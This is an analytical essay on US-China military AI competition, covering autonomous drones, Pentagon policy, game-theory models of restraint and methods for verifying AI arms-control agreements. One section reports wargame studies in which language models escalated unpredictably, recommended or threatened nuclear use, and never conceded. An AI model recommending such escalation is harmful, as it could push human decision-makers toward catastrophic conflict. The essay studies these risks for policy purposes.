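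## Whether military incentives leave room for restraint

American and Chinese commanders want AI for much the same reasons. Software can search more satellite images than any intelligence staff could, react to a missile before a crew has understood the alarm, and steer far more drones than either military has pilots for. These advantages would matter most in a war over Taiwan, which shapes planning on both sides. Neither government is likely to give them up without something in return. Whether they might give some up together depends on how much each would gain, how dangerous these systems are to the side that uses them, and what each government expects the other to do.

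### Drones, networks and a war over Taiwan

The Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest point. Many American reinforcements would have to come from Guam, about 1,700 miles away, or from farther. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, so that drones would hold up the invasion for a month while other American forces arrived.

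That plan would be hard to carry out with drones that people fly remotely. In Ukraine, three to six people typically work on a strike by one small drone, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper on battlefield software. At that rate, 10,000 drones in the air at once would need at least 30,000 people. Each drone would also need a radio link, which Chinese forces would try to jam. Software that flies the drone and picks its target removes both problems, so a military that plans to use many drones will soon want autonomous weapons.

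The Pentagon announced its first large program of this kind, Replicator, in 2023 to counter China. The program stalled because it lacked steady funding and a permanent organizational home, and in late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) (Defense One, 2026). DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times as much, as part of a $75 billion request for drones and defenses against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

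The $55 billion drone request shows what the Pentagon wants, but Congress may not approve all of it. Most of the money depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). China is also no longer the only reason for the spending. A Pentagon official explaining the drone budget to DefenseScoop (2026) cited the drone battles in Ukraine. An agreement with Beijing would therefore remove only part of the American demand for these weapons.

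The new Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7 and to have the command partly working by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Once the command exists, a treaty on autonomous weapons will face opposition from a senior officer whose whole job is to field them.

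Chinese planning starts from the strength of American networks, in which ships, aircraft and satellites constantly share data. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes to win by breaking the links between them instead of sinking every ship. Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that finding the weakest link during a battle requires processing more data, and faster, than human staffs can manage. The PLA calls the adoption of AI and related technologies "intelligentization", and in 2020 the Communist Party set a goal of speeding it up by 2027.

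It is hard to tell how far the PLA has got with military AI. In early 2024 Stokes found little public evidence of specific AI systems in service, and no Chinese weapon that appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. China had tested AI for aiming artillery and was developing the FH-97A, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Georgetown study of later procurement requests found a much broader effort, but it mostly described prototypes. Hiebert notes that state television showed armed robot dogs in combat drills in July 2025, though viewers cannot tell from a video whether a soldier was steering them by remote control. Beijing's official defense budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, about $246 billion, but it does not specify how much goes to AI or drones.

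China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese companies to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, while the Pentagon's "drone dominance" plan aims for 300,000 by 2027. The comparison is loose because most of the Chinese drones are civilian, but factories that make camera drones can switch to making armed ones. Ferguson is a technology investor with stakes in many AI companies, and he argues in the essay for spending more on military AI. One Chinese weakness he identifies is that the country has little combat data of its own for training military AI, because it has not fought a war since 1979.

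Other uses of AI help militaries before any war begins. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven, its targeting and intelligence software, a formal program with a permanent place in its plans. Stokes expected AI to help China first with cyberattacks on an enemy's command networks, where the technology was already fairly mature. US agencies warned in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had infiltrated American power, water and transport systems, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a conflict. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations.

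### What the Pentagon's directive allows

American policy puts few firm limits on these programs. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does, as the defense website War on the Rocks has pointed out. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before they enter the acquisition process and another before they are used.

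The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had ever had to go through the review. The Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, identify the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

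The directive's current status is uncertain. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to be public. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if a rushed revision cut back testing or human judgment (Gallego (2026)).

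Sources also disagree on whether the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is still in force. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon's January AI memo "apparently removed" it. But some months later, Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), written for the Arms Control Association, still described the requirement as established, though poorly defined. The requirement probably stands until the Pentagon replaces it, because a memo urging faster adoption of AI does not by itself rewrite the directive that contains it.

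Even Trump's order to speed up AI requires it to be "controllable", which the order defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. China similarly says in its 2022 paper that a person must be able to suspend a weapon. Both militaries therefore want AI they can control, so a treaty that required only this would be easy to sign but would change very little.

Any stricter treaty would have to define what it applies to, and American analysts are still arguing about that. CSIS wants the Pentagon's directive to cover software that chooses targets and sends drones to attack them, even though such software is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing terms. If Washington revises its definition every year, its lawyers will be reluctant to commit to one for decades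 in a treaty.

### Lessons from Ukraine and Iran

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces fly hundreds of thousands of drones a month and coordinate them with a software system called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. Delta combines drone video, satellite images and civilian reports, and tracks whose drone is where. Russia is hurrying to build an equivalent called Svod.

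People still direct most of these strikes. Software that recognizes targets or helps a drone navigate is already routine in Ukraine, but the evidence for full autonomy is weaker. The CSIS paper calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" and warns that Russia is already fielding such systems. But it also concludes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, finds a target and attacks with no outside help. The V2U may come close to this in some conditions.

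The Iran campaign offers better evidence about decision-support systems. Hiebert cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces used Claude in Maven to assess intelligence, plan strikes and game out battles. They did so hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic on February 27. This was allowed, because the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove the company's models, but it suggests that militaries quickly come to depend on such software. The reports do not show how much any particular strike relied on Claude.

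The risk of losing people is another reason for militaries to use machines. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members took 155 aircraft, an effort no military would make to recover a drone.

Ferguson argues that the United States lost the Iran war because it lacked huge numbers of AI-enabled drones, and that with tens of thousands a day, American forces could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets. The claim is speculative, since no military has tried anything on that scale against a country as large as Iran. But it can still influence budgets, because planners who believe it will think restraint risks losing the next war.

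### Two versions of the same game

A simple model shows why two governments might both deploy a weapon even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to deploy an AI-enabled weapon or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

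| | China restrains | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back from deploying military AI, the United States scores 4 by deploying it and 3 by holding back. If China deploys, the United States scores 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Deploying scores higher in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore deploy and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting China would not help, because the United States would still do better by deploying even if its president were certain that China would hold back.

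Now suppose the weapon is prone to accidents and might shoot down a friendly aircraft or start a fight nobody wanted. If this danger cuts the value of deploying alone from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other numbers unchanged, the best choice for the United States depends on what it expects China to do. If China restrains, the United States now does better by restraining too (3 instead of 2.5), but if China deploys, deploying is still better (2 instead of 1).

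Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's judgment, that China will restrain. The average payoffs are:

- Restraining: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- Deploying: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Restraining is better when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. Beijing's payoffs are the same, so it needs the same confidence in Washington. This version is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

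In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would have to penalize cheating enough to deter it, because both sides would be tempted to cheat however much they trusted each other. In the stag hunt, it would only have to convince each side that the other would comply. That is easier, but still difficult when both militaries are visibly buying drones. Each new program is a reason to put *p* well below two-thirds, and a country that stopped alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1.

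The two-thirds figure depends entirely on the chosen numbers. If deploying alone is worth *x*, the required probability is 1/(4 − *x*). When *x* is 2, the probability is one-half, and when *x* is 3 or more, no amount of trust is enough. Better testing reduces accidents, which raises the value of deploying alone. This can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, leaving the two governments with less reason to give up the weapons.

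The model also leaves out several features of the real rivalry:

- **Unequal strength.** Restraining while the rival deploys could mean losing a war over Taiwan. If that outcome is worth 0 to one side instead of 1, it needs to be 80 percent sure of the other's restraint.
- **Repeated play.** Governments make these choices year after year and can answer cheating by deploying too. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if each side values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, and if it can see what the other has done. But a government that expects a decisive war soon may care little about later rounds.
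- **Third countries.** If Russia deploys whatever the other two do, their mutual restraint is worth less to them. A fall from 3 to 2.5 in the accident-prone version is enough to make deploying at least as good as restraining at any level of trust.

Governments can also accept partial limits, for example by keeping a weapon but restricting where it operates. Interests differ within each government, so a commander may want a weapon that a president would gladly trade away.

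### Accidents and misplaced trust

The stag hunt describes reality only if accidents greatly reduce the gains from deployment. Automated weapons have killed friendly troops. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise and killed nine soldiers, though investigators and outside experts disagreed about whether software was to blame.

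Armies kept these weapons after the accidents. The US Army changed how it used the Patriot but kept it in service, because a unit under missile attack needs a weapon that reacts within seconds. The accidents therefore seem to have lowered the value of air defense weapons by much less than the model's 1.5 points.

People also make mistakes when the computer's data are correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Supporters of automation can fairly argue that relying more on the computer might have saved the passengers.

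The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 people in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short training course could increase automation bias. However, most participants were members of the public under no real danger, so the result does not show how officers behave in battle.

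Kimball worries that in a nuclear crisis, software might give commanders a list of responses that leaves out the creative ones a person would have thought of. A leader who chose from that list would have made the final decision, as the Lima statement requires, without seeing the best way out.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. He was right, as satellite sensors had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. A computer with authority to launch would not have taken the small number of missiles into account unless somebody had programmed it to.

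### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how large language models behave in imaginary crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment. In each run, one model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. The five models were GPT-4, an untuned base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the countries they played tended to build up arms against one another. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

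That study had no human players, so it could not show whether the models were more aggressive than people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with several OpenAI models in a fictional US-China crisis. The experts and models took broadly similar approaches but differed on many particular actions, and the models were more aggressive in some settings. When a model simulated a discussion among several advisers, the advisers agreed with one another too easily.

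Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI later tested more models on a larger set of questions. They collected 66,473 data points on how models choose among policies in a crisis, according to CSIS's May 2026 article *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Qwen2, a Chinese model, picked the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as aggressive, followed by China's DeepSeek. Some models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

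A follow-up study put seven American and Chinese models in nuclear crises. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time, and DeepSeek and Qwen each threatened nuclear use in about 20 percent of cases. The article concentrates on the Chinese models, but in conventional crises two American models did about as badly as the worst Chinese one, so those figures do not support such a sharp contrast between American and Chinese models.

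Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

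These figures do not show a trend, because the 45 percent is a share of answers to set questions, while the 95 percent is a share of whole games, each with many chances to escalate. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The games also had no real casualties, and a model may treat an invented crisis as fiction. None of the studies measured how a general would react to a model's advice, which matters more than what the model would do if it were in charge.

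The results changed greatly with the model, the country and the deadline, and this is the most useful finding about incentives. A military that cannot predict how its AI adviser will behave has a selfish reason to keep it away from nuclear decisions. It also has a reason to care what the other side uses, because an overconfident model in either the United States or China could drag the other country into a war. CSIS proposes that both governments test any AI system for bias toward escalation before using it in nuclear, military or crisis decisions. They could do this without showing each other their models or secret data.

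### Nuclear launch and conventional weapons

For **automated nuclear launch**, the incentives to deploy are weak. Suppose handing the launch decision to a machine is worth 2 to a country that does it alone and 0.5 if both do it, because a false alarm in one system could set off the other. If the other numbers in the table stay the same, restraint is better whatever the rival does. It yields 3 instead of 2 if the rival also restrains, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the rival does not. Neither side then needs much trust in the other. A country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might value automation more highly, as Soviet planners did when they built Perimeter. But submarines, mobile missiles or officers with authority to launch could also protect its ability to retaliate.

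Politics in both countries fits this version. Stokes expected Chinese leaders to hesitate before using AI for strategic decisions such as nuclear use, because the Party insists on central control. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would forbid AI to make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Republicans accepted the text, which came largely from Democrats. The same bill, according to Liang, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the senators evidently saw no conflict between that goal and the nuclear ban.

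Governments have stronger incentives to use AI in the steps just before the launch decision. Software that spots an incoming missile sooner gives a president more time to think, so even a cautious government would want it. The bill did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separately proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Kimball suggests "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop an AI system from moving toward nuclear escalation. These would let a government keep the early warning while limiting what the software could do with it.

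The prisoner's dilemma better describes drones and targeting software in a war. A drone that can find its target despite jamming may determine whether an invasion fleet reaches Taiwan, and a commander who needs an hour to choose targets may lose launchers to one who needs a minute. The worst accidents often harm civilians or low-ranking soldiers, while the leaders who decide to deploy get the military benefit, so the risk of such harm may not deter them. Uncontrolled escalation to nuclear war would matter more to them, but neither government seems to think that a single conventional drone makes that likely.

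Russia also makes restraint harder. In a 2023 UN debate, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many countries cared most about human control, but said that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Washington would want autonomous weapons against Russia even if it fully trusted China. Beijing has little reason to fear Russian drones for now and could benefit from them. Ferguson thinks China probably already acquires battlefield data from Russia, which would let the PLA learn from autonomous weapons it had promised not to use. Washington and Beijing could limit an agreement to the western Pacific, but American cargo planes could move drones there from Europe within days.

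Targeting software is also hard to restrict because a military benefits from it even when it isn't fighting. Maven's operators use the same images and maps to follow a Chinese exercise as they would to attack it. Cyber operations are similar, since spying with AI is useful every day and rarely harms the country doing it. The exception is spying on nuclear command networks, which risks escalation. Lonergan notes that both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions, even as they compete over almost everything else.

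Conventional restraint looks more plausible in peacetime. Letting an armed drone fire on its own while it patrols near a Chinese frigate has little military benefit, because there is no urgent target and a mistake could start the war the drone is there to deter. The incentives in those encounters are much closer to a stag hunt, and both navies would give up little by following Kahl's rule that a human must authorize any shot. Once a war began, each side would again gain more by letting its drones fire on their own. Military incentives therefore leave more room for a rule that applies until war begins than for a ban on the weapons themselves.

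## Whether either side could check the other's compliance

A drone that needs a person's approval before it fires can have the same hardware as one that does not. If the United States and China banned autonomous weapons and let inspectors visit each other's air bases, an officer could tell the inspectors that each armed drone sends an operator a picture of its target and waits for permission to attack. The inspectors could photograph the drones, weigh them and take one apart, but they could not confirm the claim that way because whether a drone waits depends on its software. Technicians could load the lawful version on the morning of the visit and replace it the same evening.

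Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check than compliance with a nuclear one, because nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors distinguished two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI offers no comparable measurement. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

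McGuire's claim that nobody could verify an AI agreement is therefore nearly true of drone software, but it is too broad for other things a treaty could restrict, such as large data centers or how ships behave near each other.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms treaties are rare, because governments could remove that fear by allowing unrestricted inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom do this because inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

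Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Other governments could never be sure that the programs had ended, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war.

Inspecting a drone's software would create the same problem. An engineer who studied it closely enough to rule out a hidden autonomous mode would also learn how the drone recognizes a tank and which kinds of camouflage confuse it. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and whose military runs the relevant sites, because outsiders know less about it to begin with. That description fits China better than the United States, though both keep their targeting software secret.

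In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Each would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so neither would risk anything by signing. Some engineers working on AI verification are trying to build checks that would show whether a country was complying and reveal almost nothing else.

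*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe, explains why some technologies are harder to control than others. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to look more closely to find violations. If armies and companies use the technology widely, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies they studied.

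| | Military and civilian versions look different | Military and civilian versions look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear fuel production: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

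Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used in both military and civilian settings and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. The only agreement they found covering such a technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, and think efforts to limit it will fail even if both sides would benefit.

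That forecast rests on limited evidence. The dead zone contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments do not seem to have seriously tried to limit. A technology can also move out of the zone it started in. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the United States demanded inspections to tell them apart. It dropped the demand after the missiles moved into underground silos.

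Governments could try to make autonomous weapons easier to recognize by forbidding armed drones to carry processors powerful enough to identify targets. Inspectors could then look for hardware rather than software. But such processors are small and cheap, and a drone may need one just to find its way when an enemy jams its satellite signal.

Domestic politics, as well as technology, can affect what governments will accept. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

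### How much detection is enough

Inspections only have to detect violations often enough that a country expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. An extension of the prisoner's dilemma shows how often that is. As before, each country scores 3 if both hold back and 4 if it deploys a banned weapon while the other holds back. If the other side detects the cheating, it deploys the weapon too, and the cheater scores only 2.

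Let *d* be the probability of detection. The average payoffs are:

- Complying: 3
- Cheating: 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d*

Complying is better when 3 is greater than 4 − 2*d*, that is, when *d* is above one-half. A country that expects inspectors to catch it cheating six times out of ten does better by complying, even if it has no goodwill toward the other side.

The probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the value of cheating undetected. If that value is 6, because cheating could decide a war over Taiwan, the probability must exceed three-quarters, and if the value is 10, the probability must exceed seven-eighths.

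Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington typically keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. A cheater that is detected but not punished still scores 4. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that a detected violation draws a response must exceed one-half. If inspectors catch 80 percent of violations but their government responds to only 60 percent of those, it responds to 48 percent of all violations, which is too few.

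Inspectors are also more likely to catch a violation that takes years. If they have a 20 percent chance each year of finding a secret data center, they have a 59 percent chance of finding it within four years, so a slow project is risky even if each year's inspection is weak. But an army could keep a drone's autonomous mode in storage and load it on the first day of a war, and inspectors might then discover the violation only when the drones attacked.

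False alarms are another problem, which Coe and Vaynman leave out of their model. If inspectors check 100 sites a year with a test that wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones, they will make about two false accusations each year. Governments would need a way to handle an unclear result without ending the treaty, such as asking for an explanation and then inspecting the site more closely.

### Finding the chips

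Two technical reports examine verification methods in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Both reports deal mainly with AI that needs large numbers of advanced chips, so they suit a cap on training, such as the one in the draft agreement on the most capable AI, much better than a ban on autonomous weapons. Scher and Thiergart do not cover those weapons, and Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may be enough for a narrow military task.

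Suppose the two governments cap the size of training runs. To check whether China is secretly exceeding the cap, the United States could use satellites to look for new data centers and power lines. Scher and Thiergart think this monitoring could be ready in less than a year, but satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI, and some data centers look like other industrial buildings. China could also build data centers underground.

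Intelligence agencies could also use informants, intercepted messages and hacking. They would not need China's permission, which makes this the easiest method to start and the hardest to negotiate away. But their evidence is difficult to share, because American officials who accused China on the basis of a secret source might have to choose between proving the charge and protecting the source.

Each government would declare its large data centers, the chips in them and the work they do, which would give inspectors specific claims to test. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks: confirming that the declared work really took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large jobs, and that no large group of chips is missing from the list. A cheater would exploit whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in declared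 data centers but only 30 percent of those in hidden ones, a cheater would use a hidden one, and the chance of detection would be about 30 percent, well below the threshold of one-half.

**Inspections** of the declared sites could start with a simple count. Inspectors would match the identification numbers on a sample of chips to the list and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think the counting could begin within a year, and that round-the-clock monitoring of everything entering or leaving the sites could begin within two years. New chips would be fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Finding chips already in use would be much harder because there are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. China would have particular trouble declaring chips that its companies had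 smuggled in.

### Learning what the chips are doing

Counting a data center's chips can show that it could train a large model, but not whether it is doing so. One check requires little new technology. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to exchange much less. Inspectors could have a data center divided into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The center could still run a chatbot but would be very inefficient at training a large model.

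Scher and Thiergart think these limits could be ready in less than a year, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limits could hamper some permitted work, such as processing video, and researchers keep improving methods of training over slow connections.

Inspectors could also repeat random parts of each training run on separate computers and compare the results with detailed records kept by the data center. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method needs one to five years of development. Both governments would have to trust the computers that repeat the work, because the records would contain some of the most valuable secrets in the AI industry.

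Secure hardware might eventually automate much of this. A chip's location could be roughly verified by measuring how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years. A more ambitious design seals existing chips in a box with a second processor that monitors their work, and the box destroys the chips if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think one version could take less than two years to design and test, but they estimate two to five years for hardware that can reliably detect what the chips are doing. If it worked, inspectors would learn whether the chips had been used within the rules and almost nothing more, which is close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model.

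Baker and colleagues are more cautious about hardware. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a government could spend billions doing the same. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The two countries also distrust each other's suppliers, so officials in each would look for hidden functions in any device from the other.

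Scher and Thiergart's figures are rough estimates from 2024 that assume strong political support, so the methods they expected within two years are not necessarily ready now. They also point out that inspectors who could read all the code on a data center's chips could do much of the verification today without new technology, but those inspectors would see what governments most want to hide. If the two countries want better methods, they will have to start the research before they need a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any US government project to build human-level AI include a team for this purpose.

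### Asking people and keeping records

The methods that need the least preparation rely on people. At least 287 people contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. Any of them might expose a secret violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use. They suggest rewards, anonymous reporting, and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it hard for an employer to stop someone from speaking. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for contradictions in their answers.

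Nobody knows how well relying on insiders to report violations would work against a government determined to cheat. It could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. A Chinese officer who told foreign inspectors about a secret program could face execution for espionage. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a violation will also require fewer people, so there will be fewer who could report it.

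Interviews could help inspectors check limits on autonomous weapons, where chip counts would not. An army that plans to let its drones attack on their own has to test that mode, write instructions for it and train units to use it, so many soldiers would know about it. But those soldiers would also know their unit's tactics and weaknesses, so commanders would want to limit what inspectors could ask.

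Another way to check compliance for weapons is to record human approval of attacks. Each time an operator was asked to approve a drone attack, the drone could store the picture of the target, the time and the operator's reply. A computer would turn this record into a short code and send only the code to the other government. If the two sides later disagreed about an attack, inspectors could ask for the full record and check that it produced the same code, since a changed record would produce a different one.

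The code would show that nobody had altered the record afterward, but not that a person had made the decision, because a program could press the button just as easily. A government could also leave some of its drones out of the system. The number of codes it sent would reveal how many targets its forces were considering. The records would be useful after a single incident in peacetime, when both governments wanted to calm things down, but neither would send them during a war.

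### What inspectors could check for each use

| Use | Most useful checks | What a cheater could still hide | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Briefings on procedures, interviews with launch crews, intelligence | Software that can send a launch order | Poor, but there is little reason to cheat |
| Autonomous weapons | Approval records, observation of exercises, study of captured drones | A mode that attacks without approval | Poor in war, better in peacetime |
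| Decision-support systems | Approval records, staff interviews | How carefully an officer checked a target | Very poor |
| Cyber operations | Searches of one's own networks, intelligence | Unused tools, and whether a person gave the order | Poor for tools, fair for some intrusions |
| Large training runs | Chip counts, slower connections, repeated work, whistleblowers | Small or scattered runs, and military use of finished models | Fair now, better after years of research |

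Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need expensive equipment that stays in one place for months. They are also the least directly connected to combat, since a cap on training would not affect the models that militaries already use.

A thorough inspection of nuclear command and control would show an enemy how warnings and orders travel through the system, and therefore how to interrupt them. No nuclear power is likely to allow that, so governments would have to settle for briefings and their own intelligence.

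Decision-support systems may be the hardest case because even a complete record might not reveal a violation. If a treaty required an officer to spend at least five minutes on each target, approval records could show whether five minutes had passed, but not whether the officer had studied the evidence or just waited. If the software ran on one of the most advanced models, some of the hardware that Baker and colleagues describe might eventually help inspectors trace where the model was running, but they still couldn't use it to determine how much thought the officer gave the model's answer.

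### Rules on conduct, and promises without checks

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what governments do instead of what they own. Inspectors would not need to look inside a drone if the rule covered only what the drone did in public. But the other side could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

How easily either side could check compliance with such a rule depends on its wording. A minimum distance between uncrewed ships and warships is easy to check, but Kahl's rule that a human must authorize any peacetime shot is harder. The shot would be obvious, but the navy that fired it could claim that someone had approved it. But by making that claim, the government would be admitting that it had ordered an attack. The alternative that Scharre and Horowitz mention, never firing first, would avoid the question of human approval, although the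 two navies might still argue about who fired first.

Sisson's rule for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems depends on whether a human gave the order, which the victim would struggle to establish. If the two countries instead banned all intrusions into those systems, an intruder's presence would be enough to show a violation. The victim would still have to find the intruder and work out which country sent it, and both governments would have to give up a valuable form of spying.

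An agreement doesn't need verification if a country would lose by cheating even if it were never caught. The detection threshold is then zero. This was true of automated nuclear launch in the earlier example, so if the numbers there are roughly right, the Lima statement needs no inspectors. The statement can still be useful because it gives officials a reason to discuss what human control requires and makes it harder for a later government to argue for automation.

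What a government gives up in return matters just as much. Dodge's warning that leaders hesitate to expose violations matters most when the honest side has given up something it would need if the other side cheated. An analysis of past agreements in War on the Rocks found that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. If an American president kept humans in charge of nuclear launches and China secretly did not, the United States would be no weaker than it would be without an agreement.

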